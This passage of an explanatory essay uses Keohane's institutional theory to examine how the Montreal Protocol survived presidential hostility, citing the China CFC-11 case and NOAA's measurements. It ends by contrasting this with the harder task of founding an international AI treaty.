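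Trump's second administration has been much more hostile to climate policy. On his first day back in office, he ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement again. In January 2026 he ordered it to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention that underlies the Paris agreement. The Montreal Protocol was not on the list. His EPA has proposed giving some industries more time to stop using HFCs, but the United States remains a member of the protocol, and the schedule for repairing the ozone layer has not changed.

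This supports Keohane's argument, as does the case of banned CFCs from China. In 2018, scientists at NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again. In 2019, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the Chinese government closed down illegal production. This happened during Trump's first term, without the president leading the effort. Keohane's argument relies on members being able to see who is breaking the rules, and in this case they could.

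But the members needed American measurements to see it. Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have closed the research office of NOAA, a federal agency. NOAA was still publishing ozone readings from the South Pole in October 2026. If it stopped, other countries' stations could fill some of the gap, but probably not all. The treaty has therefore continued after presidents lost enthusiasm for it, but it has not had to manage without American money and scientists.

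Keeping such a treaty is also much easier than founding one. American companies stopped making CFCs for most uses three decades ago, so leaving would save them almost nothing, and the trade rules would make it harder for them to sell their replacements abroad. The United States stays in the treaty unless a president acts to leave it. In 1987, doing nothing would have left the world without a treaty, as it would with AI today. An AI treaty would have to survive its first years without a cheap substitute, an industry that had already adapted, or trade rules that made leaving expensive. Keohane himself thought that setting up an institution might require a dominant state.
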